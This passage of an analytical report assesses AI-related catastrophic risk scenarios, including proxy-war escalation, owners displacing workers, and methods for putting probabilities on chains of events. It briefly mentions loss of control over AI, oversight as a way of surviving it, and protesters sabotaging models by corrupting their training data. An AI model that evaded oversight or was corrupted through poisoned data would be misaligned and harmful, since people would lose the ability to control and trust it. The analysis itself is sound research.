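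But technology can change the choices that politicians face. In Fearon's account, the decision for war is always political, and a leader who would accept a deal while power is stable may refuse the same deal when a rival is about to pull ahead. AI might also weaken the restraints that Burdette and his colleagues list, by shortening the time for crisis management or casting doubt on nuclear deterrence. And AI can make a war more likely even if the war remains unlikely. If AI raised the chance of great-power war this century from 20% to 25%, peace would still be the more likely outcome, but the chance of war would have grown by a quarter. Alex de Waal of the World Peace Foundation replies to Burdette and his colleagues that any risk above zero is alarming. But the same could be said of every danger, and a funder needs to know how large the risk is.

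### Smaller wars that draw in great powers

The scenario began with a direct confrontation, as most scenarios of this kind do. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) test whether the usual focus on great powers is justified. By non-great-power conflict they mean civil wars, proxy wars (in which outside powers back opposing sides), wars that involve smaller states, and conflicts with armed groups. Their null hypothesis is that such conflicts contribute much less to catastrophic risk than great-power war does. The alternative is that the two contributions are within a factor of ten of each other.

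The analysis divides the question into three hypotheses about what smaller wars might increase. For each, it maps the causes, breaks the risk into factors where the evidence allows, and uses published research and historical cases to assess how AI would change those factors.

| What smaller wars might increase | How | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of great-power war | Proxy wars escalate; propaganda and changing alliances damage relations; armies test AI weapons and start an arms race | Likely |
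| Expected harm from catastrophic terrorism | Fighters take their skills elsewhere; AI helps to plan attacks and coordinate groups | Likely, mainly through skills and planning |
| Expected harm from loss of control over AI | Armies deploy unsafe systems in haste; weakened states hand over decisions to AI; failures are harder to notice and contain | Possible, but too speculative to model |

Kempkey and colleagues model the risk of direct escalation as the product of four factors: the rate of smaller wars, the share in which great powers become involved on opposing sides, the share of those that escalate, and the share of escalations that nobody defuses. They assign no numbers, so the ones here are invented for illustration. With 60 conflicts a year, close to the 61 that researchers counted in 2024, if great powers oppose each other in 10% of them, 5% of those escalate dangerously, and diplomats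 defuse 95% of the escalations, the risk is 60 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.015, or about 1.5% a year. If AI cut the diplomats' success rate from 95% to 90%, the risk would double.

The Cold War therefore offers limited reassurance. Its proxy wars never became a full-scale war between the superpowers, but Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to crisis management that sometimes barely succeeded. Leaders could talk directly, had hours to decide, and could deny involvement or restrain their allies. AI may shorten the time they have to decide and make denial harder, although it could also help with crisis management.

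On terrorism, the paper uses Mexican drug cartels to show how quickly military methods spread. The cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020 and 260 in the first half of 2023. According to later reports, people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones. So far, what has spread from war zones is human skill, but the paper's conclusions depend on advanced AI also reaching smaller states and armed groups.

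The paper finds the null hypothesis "poorly supported" for great-power war and terrorism. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because the paper does not estimate the risk of great-power war and so cannot show whether the two are within a factor of ten. "Likely" also refers only to whether a risk goes up, and the rise could be tiny. A further problem for the first hypothesis is that smaller wars that matter because they lead to great-power war are part of the same risk and do not compete with it. The practical lesson still holds. Someone who wants to prevent war between the United States and China may achieve more by calming a proxy war than by negotiating about data centres, and a scenario that begins in Washington or Beijing will leave this out.

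### How much destruction AI would add

AI can do little to increase the harm from an all-out nuclear war, since existing arsenals can already destroy the major cities of both sides. It could do more to increase the harm from a war that stays below that level. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes an attack in which hackers make digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes until the power surges burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. AI could also help design pathogens that escape the body's defences. Fearon worries more about terrorists with such pathogens than about states, which have to fear retaliation and the infection of their own people.

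AI could also make a later war worse by changing what states build beforehand. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that carries a nuclear warhead, partly in response to American missile defence. States that fear AI-guided first strikes may likewise build more warheads and hide them in more places. This would strengthen deterrence, but if deterrence failed, states would have more weapons to use.

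### Whether humanity would recover

Most of the deaths after a large nuclear war would probably come from hunger. Smoke from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years, ruining harvests. In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia. That estimate assumes a very large amount of soot, and researchers disagree about how much would reach the upper atmosphere. A 2018 simulation of a much smaller war, between India and Pakistan, by Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory produced far less lasting soot than earlier studies. Other climate scientists replied that the simulation included too little fuel.

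Even under the worst of these estimates, about three billion people would survive. Vermeer, in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, argues that people are too numerous and too widely spread for nuclear explosions to kill everyone. He adds that burning the most flammable places on Earth would still produce less ash than the asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, a RAND report lists what an AI would need to threaten humanity with extinction, beginning with the objective of causing it. Governments at war want to defeat an enemy, so a war would have to cause extinction by accident, and its effects would have to reach every refuge.

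There is much less evidence about permanent collapse, and nobody knows how likely it would be, because no industrial civilisation has ever collapsed worldwide. Three billion survivors would include engineers, doctors and farmers, and some countries in the southern hemisphere might keep working governments. But the survivors would be less able to withstand the next catastrophe, as the RAND report also warns.

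For now, a scenario builder should usually treat great-power war as a risk factor and ask how much it raises the chance of a later, permanent loss. Survivors might face an engineered pandemic without working hospitals or laboratories. A victor might impose a dictatorship on everyone else. Or governments might take risks with AI they would never accept in peacetime. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials who dread losing an AI race could tolerate a more than 10% chance of losing control of their own system. Officials could take that risk even without a war, so a treaty that prevented war but let the race continue would leave the danger in place.

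## A worked scenario of conflict between owners and workers

Most people have some power because others need their work. Employers have to pay them, governments rely partly on their taxes, and rulers need enough of them to cooperate. In this scenario, AI ends that dependence. The owners of AI systems and hardware receive most of the income, everyone else loses the means to object, and the division becomes permanent or ends in violence.

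Dafoe left open how a struggle between owners and workers could have an irreversible result. The economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a small elite that no longer needs the rest of humanity. He treats this as a tail risk, unlikely but with extreme consequences. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect states and companies to stop investing in people once AI earns their revenue. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe people slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles. They think institutions have served people fairly well largely because they needed people to function. In their account, nobody has to plot to seize power, and the owners may lose control along with everyone else.

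### AI replaces most paid work

Drago and Laine's scenario starts in large offices, with an AI system that does a junior employee's job faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Most firms would at first hire fewer juniors rather than dismiss anyone, then start layoffs when a recession or a bad quarter gave them a reason. As AI improved, the cuts would move up to managers, and a few boards might eventually replace the chief executive with AI, a step Drago and Laine call their most speculative. They expect manual work to last longer because robots lag behind software. Regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow the whole process.

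Earlier machines destroyed many jobs, but new jobs replaced them. Carvalho doubts that this will happen again. Those machines mostly did physical work, so people could move to jobs that required intelligence. If AI does those jobs too, there may be no other work for people to move to. People might also stop learning skills. Google DeepMind's first AlphaCode did about as well as the median competitor in coding contests, and its 2023 successor beat 85% of competitors. A student who reads about this has less reason to learn programming. If enough students give up, the same system could beat 95% of the next generation without improving.

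Current evidence supports only the beginning of this link. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Yet unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier (Carbonaro, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, 2026). In Drago and Laine's first stage, hiring would be weak but layoffs few, and Irwin and Brown suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) that AI may be affecting the labour market in this way.

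The same figures could have other causes. The American workforce is ageing and immigration has fallen, so employers need to create fewer jobs to keep unemployment steady. Economists quoted in Lichtenberg's *'Welcome to the new zero'* (2026) think the number needed may now be close to zero. A better test compares people of the same age in jobs that AI can and cannot do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 working paper by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, did this with American payroll data. It found that employment of workers in their early twenties had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. This supports the claim that juniors lose out first, but the decline is far smaller than the loss of most paid work.

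### Income shifts to the owners of AI

Workers have received about 60% of US output for more than a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Carvalho cites research from 2022 that puts their share at its lowest since the Great Depression. The two claims are compatible, since a share that hardly moves can reach its lowest level in decades by falling a few points. Carvalho also blames offshoring and weaker unions for part of the decline, so a further fall would not by itself be evidence of AI's effect. Both figures date from before AI agents did much paid work, so they don't support this link in the scenario, but they show how unusual a collapse in the workers' share would be.

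Suppose output is 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. AI then triples output while the workers' share falls to 20%. Workers still receive 60 (20% of 300), but owners receive 240. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. People may live as well as before, or better, but a shrinking part of the economy serves their wishes. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet even their basic needs, for example because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

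Ownership could also become very concentrated. In Carvalho's account, governments that want to win the AI race exempt AI companies from rules on energy, land and data. The companies buy up power plants and chip makers. Other firms dismiss their staff, reorganise around AI, and then have to pay whatever the AI companies charge. If advanced AI were cheap to develop and run, its developers would have much less power over other firms, although Carvalho thinks large platforms that sell AI services might still dominate. Cheap AI would still replace workers, so the later steps in the scenario do not depend on how many owners there are.

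It is also unclear whether the same people would remain the owners. Today, a rich investor has to find talented people and persuade them to help, some of whom become rich themselves. Drago and Laine point out that anyone with enough money could instead buy copies of a brilliant AI researcher. They fear that whoever holds capital when AI replaces labour will keep that lead permanently. One historical reason for doubt is Beren Millidge's example, cited by Kulveit and colleagues, of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But a change of owners would help workers only if some of them became owners.

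### Governments stop depending on workers

If the government in the example above taxes all income at 30%, workers pay 18 of the 30 it collects before AI. Afterwards they still pay 18, but the total is 90, so their share of revenue falls from 60% to 20%.

Drago and Laine compare this with "rentier states", which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. A government funded this way gains little by educating its people. They would see the same danger in a state that came to rely on AI companies as oil states rely on oil. Oil supplies about 30% of public revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In 2022 all corporate taxes together supplied 11.5% in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Observers could watch for a rise in the share that comes from AI companies.

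Rentier states vary widely, however, in how they treat their people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers like Oman's are generous because they face a threat of revolt. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund. A government whose income does not depend on workers can therefore neglect them, but does not have to. Drago and Laine reply that few states are as well governed as Norway, and that oil states have a reason to develop other industries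 because oil, unlike AI, runs out.

The two accounts disagree about the government's finances. In Drago and Laine's account, the state can grow rich on taxes from AI companies, while Carvalho fears that it could run short of money. For example, a wealthy family might convert its car factory to make robots that grow its food and clean its houses. The family would no longer sell anything, so the government would have nothing to tax. Anyone writing a scenario has to choose between these versions, because voters could force the state to pay everyone a basic income only if it had the money.

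Carvalho thinks the elite would have no incentive to support a basic income. But he also writes that politicians cannot dismantle today's welfare states, which he considers unaffordable. Retired people can't strike, but democracies protect their pensions because they vote. Carvalho's argument therefore works only if voting loses its power too. Kulveit and colleagues worry that even if a basic income arrives, it would make people depend on a state that no longer depended on them, so the economic problem would become a political one.

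### Strikes and revolts stop working

In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites gave up some of their wealth and power because they feared strikes and revolution. Carvalho argues that AI could remove both fears, because owners would no longer need the strikers and the state could use AI surveillance and robots against a revolt. He cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the systems helped suppress it. He adds that people absorbed in virtual worlds that AI makes for them might not want to protest at all.

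The Chinese evidence is relevant, but it comes from an authoritarian state whose police were still human, so we cannot use it to predict what would happen in a democracy where half the voters had lost their jobs. The order in which jobs are automated also matters. If robots continue to lag behind software, the electricians who maintain data centres could still stop the owners' business long after most office workers had lost their leverage.

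Drago and Laine warn against relying on the threat of revolt, even where it has worked. The ruler still has an incentive to neglect people and can withdraw his concessions later, and better surveillance and cheap drones may defeat the next uprising.

Workers have a reason to fight early, because owners could promise them a generous income for ever but nothing would make the owners keep that promise once they no longer needed anyone's work. Fearon's model of preventive war has the same structure. If workers received shares in AI companies while they still had leverage, they would depend less on a promise, though they would still need courts willing to enforce their rights.

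### The division becomes permanent or ends in violence

In Drago and Laine's best case without reform, the world resembles a richer and more unequal Norway. Everyone lives well, but nobody can rise, and people owe their status to what a relative did before AI, such as working at OpenAI. In a worse case, AI trillionaires form a permanent aristocracy. In the worst case, an economy that puts AI power ahead of people slowly drives humanity extinct. Carvalho goes further and suggests that an elite served by robots might see no reason for the masses to exist.

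This last link has the least support. Carvalho explains why owners would gain nothing from keeping other people alive, but not why they would refuse to do so at trivial cost. If output grew twentyfold, from 100 to 2,000, paying workers their original income of 60 would take 3% of the total, which a few generous owners could afford. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that generous owners would lose out to competitors, since land and energy used for people are not available for AI. The dispute therefore depends on whether owners have to compete for survival, because competition may force them to choose between generosity and power.

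The division would also be hard to undo. Drago and Laine draw on Walter Scheidel's history *The Great Leveler*, which attributes every large reduction in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse or pandemics. If he is right, the usual ways of reducing extreme inequality are themselves disasters. An uprising in a state with nuclear weapons could do lasting harm whichever side won.

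### Jedlička's objection

Workers in this chain do very little in response to what happens to them. Jedlička thinks such passivity makes gradual scenarios implausible. He mainly criticizes gradual disempowerment and Kasirzadeh's perfect storm, in which society slides into disaster and the growing harm hardly ever provokes resistance that would check it.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much protests and new laws could matter. If AI removes 4% of today's jobs every year, 40% are gone after ten years and 80% after twenty. If protests and new laws reduce that yearly loss by one percentage point for every 10 points of jobs already lost, about 26% are gone after ten years and 35% after twenty, and the total never passes 40%.

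According to Jedlička, such resistance would depend on what workers believe about AI, whether or not they are right, and on their ability to act together. Workers who blame AI for layoffs that bad management caused may still organise against it. To act together they need a shared identity, shared goals and organisations, and the skilled professionals whom AI threatens may be better at this than earlier displaced workers were.

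Others would organise in AI's defence. Employees of AI companies, their suppliers and everyone else whose income depended on the industry could form a wealthy bloc of "AI-loyalists". Personal feelings might strengthen both camps, because some people will grow attached to AI companions while others will resent systems that seem to limit their freedom.

Countries would also respond differently. The European Union has strong worker protections and social insurance, which may soften the shock. China's Communist Party can control both the use of AI and public debate about it. The United States has relied largely on voluntary rules. Jedlička therefore expects countries to follow different paths, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss of influence. He adds that the conflict could begin before AI can replace most workers, simply because people expect that it will. He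 uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the expectation of a technological one.

Jedlička's historical cases are better evidence that new technology provokes opposition than that opposition prevents harm. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived. Marx predicted a struggle between workers and capitalists. Movements that adopted his theory helped bring about such struggles, while their opponents organised against them. The printing press spread the ideas of the Reformation and may have contributed to the Thirty Years' War. The best example of opposition preventing harm is in Carvalho's essay, where fear of revolution leads governments to build the welfare state.

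Resistance to AI already exists on a small scale. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes against the development of advanced AI, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023, which won contract rules on the use of AI. He accepts that current protests are too small to stop AI from spreading. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed them, so their success is weak evidence of how workers whom AI has already replaced would fare.

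### What Kulveit and colleagues could answer

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which would make them richer still. This amounts to Jedlička's countermobilisation with most of the money on one side. They could add that even a successful protest movement might win only a basic income, and so leave people dependent on the state. If unrest continued, police with advanced AI might predict and prevent it.

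They also respond to the point that countries differ, arguing that a country that limits AI to protect its people may fall behind. The strongest economies could then be the ones whose people have the least influence, and other countries would have to copy them or accept being weaker.

These answers are strongest late in the process. In the early years people still work, vote and staff the police, so AI's supporters would have to win nearly every political contest before the machines could protect them. Kulveit and colleagues show that these supporters would have advantages, but not that these would be enough. The argument from competition also depends on how much a country would lose by being cautious. If Fearon is right that AI will not enable anyone to conquer a nuclear power, a country with nuclear weapons could accept slower growth without risking invasion.

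Jedlička does not claim that resistance will succeed. He writes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades or even permanently. Gradual disempowerment might also proceed for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. He admits that he has not turned his mechanisms into a procedure for building scenarios. He does establish that anyone who writes a scenario without opposition has to explain why there is none.

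### Harm, cause or brake

Conflict between classes can play three different parts in a scenario, and each requires a different argument.

| Part played by the conflict | Example | What the builder has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| The harm itself | Owners defeat workers and rule a permanent underclass | Why nobody can ever reverse the result |
| A cause of further harm | Riots bring a dictator to power | How much the conflict raises the chance of the later loss |
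| A brake | Strikes and elections win shared ownership or limits on AI | Why it works early enough and in enough countries |

The same general strike could lead to any of these outcomes, depending on who controls the police, whether employers still need the strikers and what other countries do. Someone building a scenario should say when the strike would fail if they treat it as a brake, and subtract any harm it prevents if they treat it as a cause of harm.

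### Using unrest to win a ban on advanced AI

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, propose using mass unemployment to win support for an enforceable international ban on research into advanced AI, or at least a long pause, to protect humanity from extinction. Other philosophers had suggested using AI accidents for this purpose. But a serious accident may never come, or may come too late, and companies can present a small one as a glitch they know how to fix. Mass unemployment would be harder to explain away, and it would also bring in unions and small businesses that have no interest in debates about AI safety.

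The plan requires jobs to disappear suddenly. If they go slowly, governments can calm people with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore write that workers "need to feel the pain", and suggest that people who worry about AI might, for a time, support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a basic income.

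They acknowledge that this is ethically dubious but reply that society already lets firms replace workers with machines, given proper notice. The comparison is weak because a firm that automates wants cheaper production and would be just as happy if its former workers found better jobs, whereas this plan works only if the workers suffer.

The plan could also backfire. Mass unemployment might bring authoritarian parties to power, raise tension between states, and leave skilled and angry people with access to dangerous AI. A ban might also stop research on making AI safe. Sterri and Skjelbred have published the plan, although it depends on secrecy because workers would be unlikely to trust allies who had helped speed up their dismissal.

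They take seriously the objection that AI may become dangerous before it puts many people out of work. They answer that investors want to see profitable products before paying for more powerful systems, so widespread automation should come first. But a dangerous model could do harm while only its developer was using it, before it had replaced any workers.

A campaign could instead try to slow automation before it does much damage. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that enough people would join before the threat to their jobs was obvious. They also fear that research would continue out of sight during a ban on using AI, and that much more powerful systems would arrive all at once when the ban ended. If AI is already reducing employment in the United States, it seems to be doing so mostly through jobs that employers never fill. Sterri and Skjelbred expect such slow change to produce the least solidarity,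 and people who never got a first job cannot go on strike.

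## Putting probabilities on a chain of events

The scenarios of dictatorship, war and class conflict each need several things to happen in turn. A chain like this can be plausible at every link and still be very unlikely as a whole. To find its probability, start with the probability of the first link. Multiply that by the probability of the second link in cases where the first has happened, then by the probability of the third in cases where both have happened, and so on. For three links A, B and C:

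P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Taking earlier events into account when estimating the chance of later ones can change the result a great deal. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a small group gains control of the leading AI systems, and a 10% chance that the army replaces most of its soldiers with machines that obey one leader. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance of both. But a group with that much control could press the army to automate. The chance of an automated army might then be 40% if the group has control and only 2.5% if it does not, which still gives 10% overall. The chance of both is then 20% × 40% = 8%, four times the first answer.

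Earlier links can also make a later one less likely. If Jedlička is right that workers organise against AI as it takes their jobs, the chance that automation continues unchecked should fall with each wave of layoffs. Someone who estimates each link as if the earlier ones had not happened will miss this.

### Many links and many routes

A chain of events can be unlikely even when each link is likely. If each of six links has a 90% chance, given that the earlier ones happened, the whole chain has a 53% chance (0.9^6). At 70% each, the chain has a 12% chance, and at 50% each, it has a 1.6% chance.

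Having several routes to the same outcome, by contrast, makes it more likely. Suppose a lasting dictatorship could come about in ten independent ways, each with a 2% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 0.98^10, or 82%, so the chance that at least one happens is 18%. Showing that each route is improbable is therefore not enough to show that the outcome is improbable.

The routes are rarely independent, though. Suppose all ten depend on very rapid progress in AI, which has a 25% chance, and each has an 8% chance if that progress happens. Each route still has a 2% chance overall (25% × 8%), but the chance that at least one happens falls to 14%. With each route at 2%, that chance could range from 2%, if all ten always happened together, to 20%, if no two could ever happen together.

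Most real scenarios combine the two patterns, because a single link can happen in several ways. Forethought describes five routes by which a group could take power with AI. If each had an independent 4% chance, the link "the group takes power" would have about an 18% chance, but an analyst who considered only the hacked-weapons route would estimate 4%. It is therefore safer to define a link by its result and then list the ways of reaching it.

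### How a good story raises the estimate

A scenario can never be more probable than the outcome it leads to, because the outcome could also come about in other ways. People often judge the scenario more probable anyway, a mistake that Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In their best-known test, 142 students read about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. 85% judged "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" more probable than "Linda is a bank teller", even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

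The experiment that matters most for scenarios took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion with the suspension, more than three times as high. (These are geometric means, which keep a few large answers from dominating.)

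The same thing happened with oil. The forecasters gave a 30% drop in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance, and the same drop together with a dramatic rise in prices a 0.36% chance. In a similar test, 245 students gave a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people a 2.2% chance, and such a flood caused by an earthquake in California a 3.1% chance.

In each case the added detail supplied a cause. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it natural to ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher number raises their estimate of the probability that both occur. In another of their experiments, which supports this idea, 58% of 115 students thought it more probable that a man chosen at random was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the question paired one man's heart attack with the age of a different,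 unrelated man, the share making the error fell to 29%.

However, the forecasting experiment does not show which of the two estimates was wrong. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. Those who read about Poland may have given too much weight to a vivid story, but those who did not may have overlooked the most likely way for relations to break down. A scenario can therefore distort a forecast, or it can improve one by raising a possibility that forecasters had missed. Scenario builders can check for this by asking one group how likely the outcome is and another how likely the full scenario is. If the scenario gets the higher number, both groups should reconsider their estimates.

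Stories can also mislead by what they leave out. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios make an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a plan failing. A story about permanent dictatorship describes a successful plan in which the ruler automates the army, then the police, then the succession, and each step seems to follow from the last. The regime could also fail through a palace coup, a software fault, a foolish war or something nobody has thought of. Each of these may look improbable, but together they may be more likely than success.

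### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think that splitting a claim into steps creates the opposite error. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. At 50% each, his chance came to just under 2%. Once he had passed four, the same method would have put his chance at 25%. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, put it at 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

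Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and human reasoning, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His first complaint, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that people fail to use conditional probabilities. Silver probably pictured the weak candidate he saw in 2015 competing in the later contests. He should have pictured a candidate who had survived every earlier stage, and who would therefore have been much stronger than Silver had thought.

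Two further mistakes make the result too low. People who know the dangers of overconfidence hesitate to give any step a probability of 95% or 99%, even when the evidence justifies it. Someone who never goes above 80% will give any ten-step chain a chance of at most 11%. The list of steps may also leave out other routes to the outcome, which means the outcome could happen even if one of the steps did not.

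The multiplication rule is sound, so the error comes from the probabilities people put into it. One famous miss is weak evidence that the method usually gives answers that are too low, especially since Yudkowsky chose the example after Trump had passed most of the stages. Testing this would require many forecasts of the same events, made both in steps and all at once. People can also make an outcome look likely by listing many separate routes to it. Someone who lists 50 independent routes to catastrophe and is unwilling to put any of them below 2% will get a total probability of at least 64%.

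Carlsmith's 5% estimate for power-seeking AI is a good example to test against the charge. He reached it in 2021 by giving his six premises these probabilities:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

Modest changes to the premises could explain why his estimate rose to more than 10% a year later. Raising the first five figures to 75%, 85%, 50%, 70% and 50% gives a total of 10.6%, although none of them moves by more than ten percentage points. The total is at least this uncertain, because few people could say with confidence whether a premise deserves 40% or 50%.

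Carlsmith avoided Silver's first mistake by making each estimate conditional, and he allowed for missing routes by treating the total as a lower bound. He may still have been too cautious about individual premises. He later raised his estimate, as critics of the method would expect, but AI also improved during that year, so we can't tell from the revision whether the original method was at fault.

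### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reverse this exercise. They start from the argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity, and ask what could prevent this. They find four main possibilities. The science may prove too hard (a technical plateau), or humanity may ban the research (a cultural plateau). If powerful AI is built, its goals may keep it from destroying us (alignment), or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that would (oversight).

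Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The philosophers therefore multiply the chance that the technical plateau fails by the chance that the cultural plateau fails if there is no technical one, and continue in the same way through alignment and oversight. By "destroyed" they mean extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They work out the result for several imaginary people:

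| View | Technical plateau succeeds | Cultural plateau succeeds | Alignment succeeds | Oversight succeeds | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

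Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, perhaps at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must also give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75% if neither plateau happens, to keep the chance of destruction at or below 5% (20% × 25% = 5%). They think each survival story faces serious obstacles, so few people are justified in being as confident as the strong optimist.

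The table also shows how unstable the answer is. The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues describe this as a gap in the chance of survival, but the gap in survival is much smaller, at 34% against 99.99%. They also consider someone who gives each story a probability between 5% and 25%, and report a probability of destruction of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be 32% (0.75^4).

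Asking how humanity might survive, instead of how a catastrophe might happen, reverses the effect of caution. A hesitant person who answers "30%" to every question would put the chance of catastrophe at 0.07% using Carlsmith's six premises and at 24% using the four survival stories. The questions differ, so the two totals need not match exactly, but a gap this large suggests that the form of the questions strongly affects the result. Anyone who estimates a risk in steps should try both forms and look for the reason if they disagree.

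Cappelen and colleagues see it as an advantage that their method makes optimists explain how humanity will survive. This is a fair way to start a debate, but it does not make any particular number more accurate. Their list of ways to survive may also be incomplete, as they acknowledge. A fifth way, with a 50% chance of working if the others failed, would halve every figure in the last column.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh objects that the model suits only decisive risks. If many ordinary AI systems gradually weaken society, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, a halt in AI progress would not be enough to make humanity safe. The strong optimist puts the chance of a technical plateau at 90%. If existing systems then had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe through accumulated harm, the optimist's total risk would rise from 0.01% to about 2.7%. The objection therefore matters most for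 the lowest risk estimates. Vredenburgh would also widen the definition of catastrophe to include a world in which people survive with very low wellbeing.

She adds that small risks are easy to miss when decision-makers consider them one at a time. A regulator might reasonably approve an AI system that adds only a 0.01% chance of catastrophe. If the risks were independent, a thousand such approvals would together create an almost 10% chance of catastrophe. A rule that requires caution above some level of risk might never apply to any single decision, even if the combined risk were well above that level.

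Survival stories can also be written for political risks. Humanity avoids a permanent dictatorship if no group gains a large enough lead in AI, if other people stop the leading group from taking power, or if the regime eventually falls. Suppose these have chances of 70%, 80% and 95%, each assuming the earlier ones fail. The chance of a permanent dictatorship is then 30% × 20% × 5% = 0.3%. If the regime's chance of falling were 80% instead of 95%, the result would be 1.2%, four times as high. There is some historical evidence for estimating the first two chances but almost none for the third, because no regime has ever had AI that could replace both its police and its rulers' successors.

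### Whether governments should use these numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore such estimates, though they do not object to forecasting as an academic exercise. They argue that a democratic government has to justify its policies to the people those policies burden, such as companies forbidden to release their models openly, and that it cannot do so with a number that lacks a sound basis. They consider three possible bases for these estimates.

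A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. Insurers always have some choice about which drivers count as similar, but it makes little difference to the estimate. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed several reference classes, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and industrial accidents with many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

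Researchers can also calculate a risk from a theory of how the world works. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid strike that threatened civilisation, but they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to estimate how large such a strike would have to be. Scientists have no comparable theory of technological progress or government. Some researchers have estimated when human-level AI will arrive by comparing computers with the brain, but even with a good estimate of the date, they would not know whether people would stay in control.

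That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is a 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with a record of accurate forecasts. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the accurate forecasters gave figures very close to zero. The participants' written explanations contained much the same speculation as ordinary conversations about superintelligence.

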